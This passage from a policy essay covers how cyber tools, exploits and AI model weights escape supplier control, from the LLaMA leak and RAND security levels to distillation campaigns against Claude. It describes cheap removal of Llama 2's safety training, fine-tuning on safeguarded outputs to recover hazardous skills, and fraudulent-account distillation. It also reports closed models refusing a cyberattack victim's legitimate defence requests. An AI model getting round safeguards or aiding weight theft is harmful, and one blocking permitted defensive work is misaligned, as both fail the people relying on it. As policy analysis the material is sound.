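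Takedowns got faster. Fortra puts the average time from detection to takedown at less than a week in the United States and less than two weeks worldwide. But it gives no earlier figure, so outsiders can't tell how much of the 80% drop comes from faster takedowns and how much from criminals giving up. Losing a server after 10 days instead of 50 is a nuisance for a criminal, but 10 days may be enough for an attack. The count would also fall if criminals got better at hiding their servers. Fortra has an interest in reporting good news about its own product, but it is also better placed than most to tell an unlicensed copy from a licensed one.

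Some attackers have been using other tools. Bridewell's *2025 Cyber Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes increased adoption of Sliver and Brute Ratel, and Bridewell's *2026 Cyber Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) also singles out AdaptixC2. Anyone can download Sliver and AdaptixC2 for free without being vetted, so a criminal who gives up on Cobalt Strike can use one of them instead. The takedowns may not have caused the change, because attackers had begun adopting Sliver before the 2023 court order.

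Most don't seem to have moved. Cobalt Strike still dominated tools of this kind in Recorded Future's *2024 Malicious Infrastructure Report* (2025) and *2025 Year in Review* (2026). This is compatible with Fortra's figure, because a tool that fell from 1,000 visible servers to 200 would still rank first if its nearest rival had 150. The 2024 report also found that police actions against criminal infrastructure often had only a temporary effect.

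The campaign has probably made Cobalt Strike more troublesome for criminals to use. The 80% figure isn't evidence that they attack fewer hospitals.

### Exploits stolen from their maker

Governments buy more sensitive software, such as exploits, from specialist companies. An exploit is code that uses a flaw in a device or program to get into it. The most valuable exploits use zero-days, which are flaws that the product's maker hasn't discovered yet. The companies that develop exploits for Western intelligence agencies may have only a handful of approved customers.

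Peter Williams, an Australian, was general manager of one of these companies. The Justice Department doesn't name the company, but Bloomberg Government's *Hacking Firm Boss Pleads Guilty to Stealing, Selling Secrets* (2025) identifies it as Trenchant, a subsidiary of the American defence contractor L3Harris. In October 2025 Williams pleaded guilty to two counts of stealing trade secrets. According to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty* (2025), he used his access to the company's secure network to steal at least eight exploit components between about 2022 and 2025. The company meant to sell them only to the US government and select allies, but Williams sold them to a Russian broker that openly advertises itself as a reseller to customers including the Russian government.

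In February 2026 a judge sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison. He also had to forfeit $1.3 million, a house and luxury watches, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* (2026). He admitted that the thefts had cost his employer $35 million.

This customer list could hardly have been stricter, but it didn't help because the leak was on the supplier's side, as prosecutors also allege in the Super Micro case. No approved customer lost or sold anything, so this wasn't strictly onward diversion. The calculation of leaks among 200 recipients left out the supplier's own staff. If a company sells a file to five trusted customers, the file can leak from at least six places, including the company's own office, which may hold the most complete copy.

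Williams admitted both the theft and the sale, but much less is public about what happened next. The Treasury Department said in *Treasury Sanctions Exploit Broker Network* (2026) that the broker, known as Operation Zero, had sold the stolen tools to at least one unauthorised user. The US attorney for Washington said attackers had "likely" used them against numerous victims, but named none.

The broker also contracted to pay Williams regularly for follow-on support. Exploits stop working as manufacturers fix the flaws they rely on, so a buyer may need continuing help from someone who understands the exploits. Catching Williams presumably ended that help, although the broker kept the files.

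### An iPhone kit in three sets of hands

Another set of exploits passed between several groups, and investigators still don't know how. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes a kit of 23 exploits that can take over an iPhone when its owner opens a web page. The kit works on iOS versions released between September 2019 and December 2023.

Google's analysts first saw parts of Coruna in February 2025, when a customer of a surveillance company was using it against carefully chosen targets. That summer, a suspected Russian espionage group placed the same code on hacked Ukrainian websites, where it attacked selected visitors from one area. By the end of the year, criminals operating from China had put it on many fake finance and cryptocurrency sites. It attacked any visitor with a vulnerable iPhone and searched for information the criminals could use to steal money.

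Apple fixed the browser flaw that the kit used against the newest vulnerable iPhones in January 2024, more than a year before Google found the kit. A spy needs to get into one particular phone, so an old exploit is useless if the target installs updates, but a thief can still use it against anyone who doesn't. This may be why criminals buy such tools after governments have finished with them.

Google doesn't name Coruna's maker and calls the way the kit spread "unclear", but it suggests there is an active market for second-hand exploits. That is a reasonable inference from three users in one year, though nobody has published a record of a sale.

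There is better evidence about where the code came from. Kaspersky's *Coruna* (2026) compares the kit with Operation Triangulation, a spying campaign that Kaspersky, a Russian security company, had earlier discovered on iPhones connected to its own office network. One of Coruna's exploits is an updated version of one from that campaign. It checks for a later version of iOS, even though Apple had already fixed the flaw it uses in that version. Kaspersky thinks the developers built it from the same source code as newer exploits in the kit, and added the check for those. If so, someone with access to the original source code was still working on it in about December 2023. Kaspersky assumes that all of Coruna descends from the Triangulation tools, which is somewhat more than the match it found shows.

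The claim that Coruna is American rests on weaker evidence. Rocky Cole, a former employee of the US National Security Agency (NSA) who co-founded the security company iVerify, thinks a developer very likely built the kit for a US customer or sold it to one (Jacobs, 2026, *Leaked government-grade iPhone hacking tools now used to steal crypto and data*). English speakers appear to have written the code, and it resembles modules that public reports have linked to the US government. Russia blamed the NSA for Triangulation, and the US government never commented. Cole's view is plausible but unproven, because the language of a programmer's notes doesn't show who paid for the work, and a resemblance to Triangulation points to the US only if the NSA was behind Triangulation.

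Neither Google's report nor the Justice Department's statements connect Coruna with Williams, who was selling exploits to a Russian broker during the same period. The overlapping dates are weak evidence of a connection.

Investigators also don't know who first lost control of the kit. The maker, a broker or a government customer could have leaked it. Criminals could also have pieced it together from attacks, because an attacker has to send an exploit's code to the target's phone. Google captured parts of Coruna this way. However, one user of the kit mistakenly deployed a debug version that still contained the developers' internal names, which is easier to explain if someone passed on the original files.

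### When the approved customer is the problem

Vetting can also fail even if no customer passes the tool on. The Israeli company NSO Group sells Pegasus, spyware that can read a phone's messages and switch on its microphone. NSO says it sells only to vetted government agencies, for use against terrorism and serious crime, and Israel's defence ministry must approve the exports.

In 2021 the High Court in London found that agents of Dubai's ruler, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid al-Maktoum, had used Pegasus on the phones of his former wife, Princess Haya, and her lawyers during the former couple's court dispute over their children. The sheikh denied involvement. This would count as diversion under Marsh's definition, which includes unauthorised use, but not as onward diversion, because the spyware stayed with the state that had bought it.

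The supplier needed to know whom its customer was targeting, which even a perfect inventory would not have shown, and it needed a way to stop the customer. NSO had some control after the sale. It learned of the hacking, an adviser to the company alerted one of the lawyers, and NSO later ended the contract. A supplier has no contract to end with someone who holds a cracked copy of Cobalt Strike.

### Fixing the flaws

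When Apple fixes a flaw, every copy of an exploit that depends on it stops working on updated phones, including copies that nobody has found. Arms exporters have no comparable way to disable missing rifles. Apple even issued fixes in March 2026 for phones running much older versions of iOS, according to Libero's *Prima Coruna, ora DarkSword* (2026).

Owners still have to install the fixes. In the same month, researchers disclosed DarkSword, a newer iPhone kit that surveillance vendors and suspected state groups had been using since at least November 2025 (The Hacker News, *DarkSword iOS Exploit Kit Uses 6 Flaws, 3 Zero-Days*, 2026). The researchers estimated that 220 to 270 million iPhones were still running older software and might be vulnerable (Jacobs, *New iPhone spyware Darksword spread through hacked websites, putting millions at risk*, 2026). Within a week of the disclosure, a newer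 version of DarkSword appeared on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, where criminal groups could get and adapt it. Help Net Security's *An Instagram ad was all it took* (2026) describes what followed.

Eight months after Google's report, criminals were still using Coruna. *MoldyRoost* (Roshan and Stein, 2026) tied more than 480 advertising domains to one operation that targeted people in over 47 countries. The operation's software checked each visitor's version of iOS and chose among four exploit kits, including one intended for phones patched against DarkSword. Installing a fix therefore protects people against one kit, but criminals look for another that still works.

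The company that developed an exploit could speed this up by telling Apple about the flaw as soon as it discovered a theft. But a fix would also stop the exploit working for the company's paying customers, who may be in the middle of an investigation. The company therefore has a reason not to report the flaw, and to hope that the thief doesn't expose it. Fortra doesn't face this choice with Cobalt Strike, which testers use after they have broken in. No single fix would disable it, so defenders have to learn to recognise it and investigators have to keep finding the servers.

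### Suing and sanctioning

Courts can do the most when the defendant can be identified and has something to lose. Williams lost his freedom and his house. WhatsApp sued NSO for using its system to deliver Pegasus, and in October 2025 a US judge ordered NSO to stop targeting WhatsApp's users. The 2023 court order against the anonymous people running cracked copies of Cobalt Strike was useful mainly because internet providers could act on it.

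On the day Williams was sentenced, the United States imposed sanctions on Operation Zero, the broker that bought from him, and its owner, Sergey Zelenyuk, in the first use of an American law against stealing trade secrets, according to Baker McKenzie. Such sanctions freeze any assets in the United States and generally forbid Americans to do business with the target. They may have little effect on a broker that is based in Russia and pays its suppliers in cryptocurrency.

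## The LLaMA leak and controls on model weights

On 24 February 2023, Meta announced a family of language models called LLaMA and offered the weights to researchers it approved case by case. About a week later, anyone could download the weights.

LLaMA came in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Meta reported that the 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3, which was more than ten times larger, on most tests. OpenAI offered GPT-3 only through an API, so LLaMA gave university researchers a rare chance to study a strong model on their own machines.

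Applicants filled in an online form, and Meta considered people from universities, government, civil society and industrial laboratories case by case. Those it approved accepted a licence that forbade commercial use and sharing, then received a link to the files. The licence served as an end-use certificate. The form could help confirm that an applicant worked at a university, but it could not show whether they would pass the files to a friend or believed that everyone should have them.

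On 3 March somebody posted the weights as a torrent on 4chan, an anonymous message board. People who download a file by torrent also send pieces of it to others. Nobody has publicly identified the person responsible. Meta said only that some people had tried to get around the approval process.

One careless or rebellious recipient was enough to leak the weights. Meta later said that more than 100,000 people had asked for access, but not how many it had approved by early March. No application form can reliably distinguish someone with a one in 1,000 chance of posting the files from someone with no chance of doing so. If Meta had approved 1,000 people who each posed that small risk, the chance of at least one leak would still have been about 63%.

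### What Meta could still do

GitHub removed a popular tool for downloading the LLaMA weights after Meta sent it a copyright notice. But a torrent has no central server to take offline, and people who already had the files kept them. Meta couldn't see what they did with the model, update their copies or switch them off. Apple could make the Coruna exploits useless on updated phones by fixing the flaws they relied on, but a leaked model doesn't depend on a flaw that somebody else can fix.

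The licence still discouraged established companies from building products on LLaMA, since Meta could sue them, but it had little effect on anonymous users. Even the legal threat is uncertain, because lawyers disagree about whether copyright covers weights, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由* ("More than 60% of the AI models companies use are now Chinese", 2026).

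A supplier can make a leaker easier to identify by giving each recipient a slightly different copy. In January 2024 a watermarked copy of a model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and the company's chief executive blamed an employee of an early customer. Such marks might deter a recipient who has a career to lose, but they can't undo a leak, and someone with two recipients' copies could compare them to find the differences. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cites the LLaMA and Mistral cases when it counts one leading model, "and arguably two", as irreversibly leaked.

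### From leak to open release

Programmers soon made the weights more useful. Within days of the leak, Georgi Gerganov published a program that could run the smallest LLaMA model on a laptop by storing each weight less precisely. A Stanford University team then spent less than $600 training the same model to follow instructions.

In June 2023 two US senators, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They argued that Meta should have expected the model to spread and asked how it had assessed the risks beforehand. One risk they cited was fraud. They said LLaMA would write a message in which the sender poses as the recipient's son and says he needs money, while ChatGPT refused. Meta had released LLaMA without the training that teaches a model to refuse such requests, so the approval process was the main safeguard.

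Meta didn't tighten its vetting after the leak. In July 2023 it released Llama 2 with a licence that let most companies use it commercially for free. A year later it published the weights of a model with 405 billion parameters, and Zuckerberg argued that releasing AI openly was safer and better for developers. The leak may have influenced this by showing how much outsiders would do with the weights, but Meta also had commercial reasons for openness and had published a lot of AI research and software before 2023. It has since changed course, and @IT lists its newer Muse Spark as a closed model.

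### What harm followed?

No public evidence ties a major attack or fraud to the leaked weights. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, wrote in the week of the leak that they did not expect a wave of disinformation. They argued that propagandists could already produce text cheaply and that the harder task was getting people to see and believe it.

Criminals also had alternatives to LLaMA. In July 2023 the security company SlashNext reported that WormGPT, a chatbot sold to criminals, was supposedly based on GPT-J, which anyone had been able to download since 2021. If the seller was telling the truth, a well-known criminal product was built without LLaMA.

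The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because a fraudulent email doesn't show which model wrote it. After July 2023 criminals could also use Llama 2, so nobody could easily separate the effects of the leak from those of the open release that followed.

The evidence that people ignored Meta's terms is stronger. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to China's army had adapted a Llama 2 model for military intelligence work, although Meta's licence banned military use. Meta called the use unauthorised. The case doesn't show that the Chinese army deployed the system or gained much from it, and the researchers could have downloaded the model legally.

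LLaMA's limited abilities are probably the main reason the leak did so little visible damage. It could write a convincing scam but not carry out a long cyberattack on its own. A leak of one of the strongest models of 2026 would give anyone who obtained it much greater abilities.

### Keeping the weights from leaving

If a developer hosts its own model, there are no approved recipients who could leak the weights, but employees, suppliers or intruders could still leak or steal them. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies about how someone might steal the weights. Its report lists 38 methods, from guessing passwords and bribing staff to a military takeover of the building.

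Stealing a model's weights lets the thief skip training, the most expensive part of building it. RAND cites an estimate of $78 million for training GPT-4, while running a stolen model of that kind might cost less than half a cent per 750 words. RAND's report defines five security levels by the attackers each should withstand, and each level includes the measures from the levels below it.

| RAND level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds |
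|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Access controls, login checks, access logs |
| 2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, tracking of every copy |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Fewer people with access, joint approval of sensitive actions, software that makes copying difficult |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, encrypted processing |
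| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A dedicated standard, still at its first revision in 2026 |

Levels 1 and 2 mostly consist of ordinary good security. Keeping few copies of the weights matters even at these levels, because protecting the main copy doesn't help if someone can steal a forgotten one from a researcher's test machine. Level 2 doesn't cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest remaining risks at that level. Peter Williams, who stole his own company's exploits, was an insider with authorized access to the network.

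Level 3 therefore limits what trusted people can do alone. Most staff can do their jobs by sending requests to a model, without reading the weights file. RAND recommends that even authorised users reach the weights only through software that makes copying hard. It also recommends requiring more than one person to approve sensitive actions, which would have meant Williams needed an accomplice or a way to deceive a colleague.

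Limits on how fast data can leave a company's network make model weights slower to steal because the files are so large. Kimi K3, a large Chinese model, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (2026). A thief could copy a file of that size in about three and a half hours at one gigabit a second. If hardware limits the connection to one megabit a second, the same theft takes 144 days, which gives the company much longer to notice.

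Limiting outgoing data works well for a research cluster, which has to send out very little, but a public service has to send answers to its customers. Suppose a service produces a million tokens (fragments of words) a second, at about four bytes each. The limit has to allow about 4 megabytes a second, and at that rate 1.56 terabytes of weights could be sent out in four and a half days. A thief who hid the weights in 1% of the traffic would need about 450 days. The company also has to watch for unusual traffic, because the limit alone would not stop a theft that used most of the connection.

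At level 4, RAND adds confidential computing, in which a processor keeps data encrypted in memory and decrypts it only inside protected hardware. Someone who controls the rest of the computer can't simply read the weights, which helps when a developer rents machines from a cloud company or lets a customer run the model on the customer's own premises. In principle, the customer would have the machine but couldn't copy the weights, whereas Meta's approved researchers could copy LLaMA's weights as soon as they had downloaded them.

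Level 5 is much harder to reach. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* sets out requirements for it and describes attackers with state infrastructure and expertise years ahead of what is publicly known. RAND's experts mostly agreed about what ordinary criminals can do but disagreed much more about leading states. The evidence behind the upper levels is therefore weaker, and a company could implement every measure on the list without knowing whether it had kept out an intelligence agency.

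### What developers say they have done

Google DeepMind used RAND's levels as targets in its 2025 safety framework. It recommended roughly level 2 for a model that could significantly help someone cause mass casualties, and level 4 for one that could fully automate AI research. These recommendations don't show which level the company has reached.

Anthropic uses its own standard. In May 2025 it announced stronger protections for Claude Opus 4, including a requirement that more than one person approve access to the weights and early limits on outgoing data. It said these protections were meant to stop sophisticated criminals, but not the most capable states or sophisticated insiders. Anthropic's standard is therefore near RAND's level 3 but may not meet it, since RAND expects a level 3 system to resist insiders.

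Anthropic reported more security work in November 2026. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* describes highly restricted computing clusters for the company's most sensitive models and a plan to replace outside software with its own. Anthropic also said it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That number reflects effort, but it also shows how many weaknesses a leading developer's systems had, and it doesn't indicate how many remain.

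Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January 2027, mainly to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that outsiders saw neither the original date nor the test the company must pass before it starts. The post still accepts that the delay is real, because Anthropic also disclosed it in a securities filing, where a false statement carries legal risk. Almost all public evidence about the security of weights comes from the companies that hold them, whereas an arms supplier can at least send an inspector to a depot.

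### The export rule that nobody enforced

BIS, which also runs the chip controls, issued the first US export control on model weights in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. It applied to closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations (individual additions or multiplications). A company would need a licence to send such weights to most countries, with exceptions for companies from the United States and 18 allies.

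The largest LLaMA model was far below this threshold. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token of training text. The model had 65 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which required about 6 × 65 billion × 1.4 trillion, or 5.5 × 10^23, operations. This is roughly 1/180 of the threshold.

BIS exempted open-weight models, as well as closed models weaker than the best open ones. Requiring a licence for a model's weights makes little sense when the recipient could download an equally good model. But the exemption also meant that the control would cover fewer closed models as open ones improved.

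Two days before companies were due to start complying on 15 May 2025, the Trump administration said it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, because the rule would burden American companies and offend friendly countries. Most of the complaints concerned the rule's limits on chip sales, so the withdrawal is weak evidence about whether controls on weights would have worked. The weight controls would have governed lawful transfers, such as a company moving its model to a data centre in India, but a licence requirement would not have stopped anyone from stealing weights.

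The threshold now looks too high. In December 2026, Kaplan disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations. If BIS had kept its rule, Anthropic could have exported the weights of those models without a licence.

In the comments on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread, Vladimir Nesov argued that the word "most" in the disclosure is consistent with the largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more. If so, the rule would still have covered the weights that most needed protection. But a supplier would want to control every model above some level of danger, and training compute is becoming a poor guide to how dangerous a model is.

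Anthropic responded by proposing a lower threshold. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that since June 2026 the company had recommended 10^25 operations as the threshold for regulating large developers, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进* ("Anthropic says most of this year's Claude models used less than 10^26 FLOPs"). McCandlish also wanted regulators to consider what models can do. A lower threshold would help only for a while. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, for example, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 10^25 in two years.

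Those methods can leak as well. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five levels to the techniques developers use to build better models. It notes that someone can pass on some of these insights in a brief conversation, so a company can't protect them the way it protects a file. A rival who learns them still has to pay for training, but may need far fewer chips.

### Does secrecy only buy time?

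Even perfect security for closed weights may not keep a model's abilities exclusive for long, because other developers publish open-weight models that catch up. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this delay using a common index of test scores. For each open-weight model, he measured the time from the day a publicly available closed model first matched its score to the day its weights became public.

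Several leading open models were two to six months behind closed models at launch. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched Claude Fable 5.1 64 days after Anthropic released it. Someone who stole Fable 5.1 on its first day would have gained about nine weeks over someone who waited to download Kimi. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when it came out.

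The gap grows again between releases because a published model does not change. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Raschka also notes that companies may have had equally strong private models earlier. If so, guarding their weights would have gained more time than his figures indicate.

Other estimates are mostly similar. Epoch AI, a research organisation, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 tests and found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train for a public test, sometimes by accident, so the longer lag may better reflect how the models perform on unfamiliar work.

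The lag could also increase. Most of the best open models come from Chinese companies, which are losing access to rented American chips. American developers are making it harder for others to copy their models by training on the models' answers. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) reports that the lag could reach nine months.

Not everyone who downloads these weights can run them. Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla recommends at least 64 AI chips to run Kimi K3. The best open models that fit on a single server or chip are noticeably weaker. The hardware requirement keeps the largest models off a lone criminal's computer, but it doesn't stop a criminal group that can rent servers, let alone a state.

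### What defenders can do with a few months

A few months can be valuable if defenders use them. A developer with a model that is very good at finding software flaws can give software makers access first, so they can fix many of the flaws before an open model of similar ability arrives.

How much this helps depends on how quickly people install the fixes. Suppose owners update half of the remaining vulnerable computers each month. After a three-month lag, 12.5% are still vulnerable, and after nine months about 0.2% are. If updating half of them takes six months, as it might with hospital equipment, 71% are still vulnerable after three months and 35% after nine. A short lag therefore protects people whose browsers update automatically much better than it protects a hospital.

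Fixes can also help attackers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October 2026 study in which the open model GLM 5.3 examined security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users. It turned them into working attacks for six versions of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. Software makers can respond by shortening the time between publishing a fix and delivering it. But some dangers have no equivalent of a patch. If a model could help someone make a new pathogen, a few months would not be long enough to develop a vaccine and give it to everyone.

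### Leaving dangerous material out

Developers can also make an open model less dangerous before they release it. Training it to refuse harmful requests isn't enough. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites an experiment that removed the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 for less than $200 of computing. The safety training had only taught the model not to share harmful knowledge, which was still in the weights.

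Removing dangerous material from the training data is meant to keep a model from learning it. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model scored 33%.

Moonshot doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but gave up only about a sixth of the improvement over the previous version (9.5 of 57.5 percentage points). That is a real sacrifice for a company competing on ability, but the model is still much better at hacking than the one it replaced. Hacking is a hard case for this method because it draws on the same skills as ordinary programming. Finding and repairing a flaw takes most of the knowledge needed to attack it.

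Biology may suit the method better, because a developer can leave out detailed work on dangerous pathogens and keep most of the rest. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues filtered such material out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtering did not noticeably harm the models' general abilities, and they stayed poor at the dangerous topics even after further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text. But they could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt, and a determined group with enough good data could presumably teach them more. It is unclear how well the result carries over to much larger models, which can infer more from the data they have.

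### The case for open weights

If a developer keeps its weights closed, its customers depend on its judgement about who deserves help. @IT describes how Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, asked closed frontier models for help during a cyberattack. The models' safeguards blocked the requests, so the company defended itself with an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu. The safeguards could not distinguish a victim from an attacker, and a victim has little time to appeal during an attack.

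Open weights also let a hospital keep patients' data on its own computers, and let researchers examine a model without asking its developer. Speakers of less common languages can adapt a model that its developer wouldn't improve for them. Toh and Jain acknowledge these benefits, although they want to keep the weights of the most capable models closed. A customer who holds the weights also can't suddenly lose the service, as Ukrainian drone operators did when Starlink's speed limits changed.

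In 2024, a US Commerce Department agency concluded that the evidence didn't yet justify restricting open weights. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew. Models have improved enormously since then, so the conclusion deserves less weight now. But the advice to look for evidence of added harm is still sensible, because a leaked or published model is dangerous only to the extent that it adds to what people can already do with other models and tools.

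The White House suggested in July 2026 that it might ban American companies from using Chinese models. Nvidia's chief executive published a letter against restrictions on open models, and 235 companies had signed it by the end of that week. Google and OpenAI were among them, but Anthropic had not joined when the letter first appeared. Many of the signatories have a commercial interest in the matter, because they sell chips or services that open models make more useful. But they have a practical point, since an American ban would take Chinese models away from American companies while leaving everyone else's copies in place. By early July, Chinese models handled 63% of companies' usage on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models.

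## Resold accounts and models trained on another model's answers

A developer that offers its model only through an API keeps the weights, records every request, and can refuse requests or close accounts, but it can still lose track of who is using the model.

Subscribers share logins, companies resell access, and people open accounts under false names. An intermediary can also take a request from someone the developer has barred, send it through its own account and return the answer. The developer sees the intermediary's account but not the person making the request. An unapproved user can therefore use the model without obtaining its weights.

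### Location and ownership

Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China, Russia or Iran. For a long time, its terms dealt mainly with where a customer was located. Anthropic said in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) that firms from these places kept using Claude anyway, for example through subsidiaries in other countries. It worried that Chinese law could force such firms to share data or help the intelligence services, wherever they operated.

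Anthropic therefore extended the ban in September 2025 to companies controlled by owners in barred regions. The threshold is more than 50% ownership, direct or indirect, according to Daily Tribune's *AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese owned entities* (2025). BIS issued a similar 50% rule for its Entity List that month, but the US government suspended the rule within weeks.

A developer can easily check a customer's location, because every request comes from a network address and the customer pays with a card from some country. People can disguise both, but the developer still sees them each time. The developer can't tell from a request who owns the company that sent it, and has to search company registers, some of which don't name the final owner.

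Checks can also miss indirect control. If a Chinese company owns 60% of a Singapore holding company, which owns 60% of a London software firm, the Chinese company controls the London firm but has only a 36% stake in it (0.6 × 0.6). A rule about control should cover the firm, but a clerk who multiplies the percentages would let it through. Ownership can change after the check, too. If a Chinese investor buys a majority of an approved customer in June, the staff will still be in the same London office, sending the same kind of requests.

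An ownership rule also affects people who pose no obvious threat. As worded, Anthropic's rule would bar engineers at Volvo Cars, a Swedish company with a Chinese majority owner, even if they only wanted help with a spreadsheet.

### A market in resold access

Many people in China want to use American models and will pay for them. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a market of resellers who serve university professors, students, programmers and hobbyists. Their services, known as transfer stations, pass customers' requests to the American developer and hide where the requests came from. When a developer introduces know-your-customer checks, resellers forge documents or recruit real people to pass the checks. A recruit with a genuine passport is hard to screen out, much like the shell companies with clean records that bought chips.

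Some customers pay resellers 70% to 90% less than the official price. Resellers can charge this little partly because they use up free trial credits, split one subscription among several people, or secretly substitute a cheaper model. They also sell AI developers records of their customers' requests and the answers. A student who asks Claude for help with an essay through a reseller may therefore be producing training data for a Chinese company without knowing it.

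Anthropic's September 2026 report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, names the Chinese company SenseTime as a buyer of such records. A buyer of records doesn't need an account, so checks on account holders can't stop it. The report also says MiniMax, another Chinese AI developer, runs a reselling service through a company with no visible link to it. The service sells access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but not to MiniMax's own, and Anthropic infers that MiniMax set it up to collect training data. That seems likely, although a reseller can also make money from the fees.

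### How distillation works

Suppose a company wants its model to get better at fixing software bugs. It collects 100,000 bugs, sends each one to a stronger model (the teacher) and saves the answers. It runs the fixes and throws away those that fail. Then it trains its own model (the student) to reproduce the remaining answers, one token at a time.

At each step, the student gives a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce a penalty, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the student gave to the token the teacher wrote. The penalty is about 2.3 if *p* is 10% and about 0.1 if *p* is 90%. After millions of adjustments, the student tends to approach bugs the way the teacher did.

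In the original version of distillation, which Google researchers published in 2015, the student model copied the teacher's whole list of probabilities. The open-model researcher Nathan Lambert points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that API customers can't do this because they receive only the words the teacher chose. The student therefore learns less from each word.

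Training a model on another model's written reasoning improves it more than training it on final answers alone. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), researchers trained a small open-weight model on the written reasoning of three commercial models, and its score on a test of school word problems rose from 0.8% to between 52% and 55%. Training on questions and final answers alone raised it to only 3%. Some of the gain may come from learning to lay out answers as the test expects, because the starting score was so low. The reasoning helped much less on a harder mathematics test, where the model scored 12% to 16% after training on it and 11% after training on questions and answers alone.

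After this stage, a developer usually has the student practise on tasks that a program can check, and reinforces the attempts that succeed. The teacher can also help by writing tasks or grading attempts, but the student has to make the attempts itself.

Most distillation is unobjectionable. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who leads a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of Google, which distils its large Gemini models into faster, cheaper ones (Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). Academics also distil commercial models, and developers generally accept this if the result won't compete with their products.

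A supplier that relies on revocation can cut off new answers by closing an account, but the customer keeps the answers it has saved and the student model it trained on them. If the customer then publishes the student's weights, anyone can download abilities that began as a service the developer could switch off. However, Toner says that distillation can't steal a whole model and only lets a developer speed up or skip parts of the training.

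A student model doesn't automatically inherit its teacher's safeguards, and having the teacher refuse dangerous questions doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) trained open models only on answers that another model's safeguards allowed. This still closed about 40% of the capability gap between those models and an unrestricted one in one hazardous field.

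### The February 2026 report

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude without permission. It said that together they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to get Claude's answers to more than 16 million requests.

| Company | Exchanges | What it wanted from Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of other answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
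| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, use of software tools, image understanding |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding, use and coordination of software tools |

MiniMax accounts for nearly four-fifths of the exchanges. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, got most of the attention but made less than 1% of them.

The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each (16 million ÷ 24,000). Anthropic doesn't say how long the campaigns lasted. If they took two months, each account averaged 11 exchanges a day, which is fewer than many programmers send. Some accounts were much busier, however. Anthropic says that Moonshot used hundreds of accounts, and even if it had 1,000, they would have averaged 3,400 exchanges each.

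The content of a single request would not reveal much either. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully. Thousands of honest customers might write something similar. But tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts, all exercising the same narrow skill, look suspicious.

Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Stealing the old model's weights would not have let MiniMax switch to the new model so easily.

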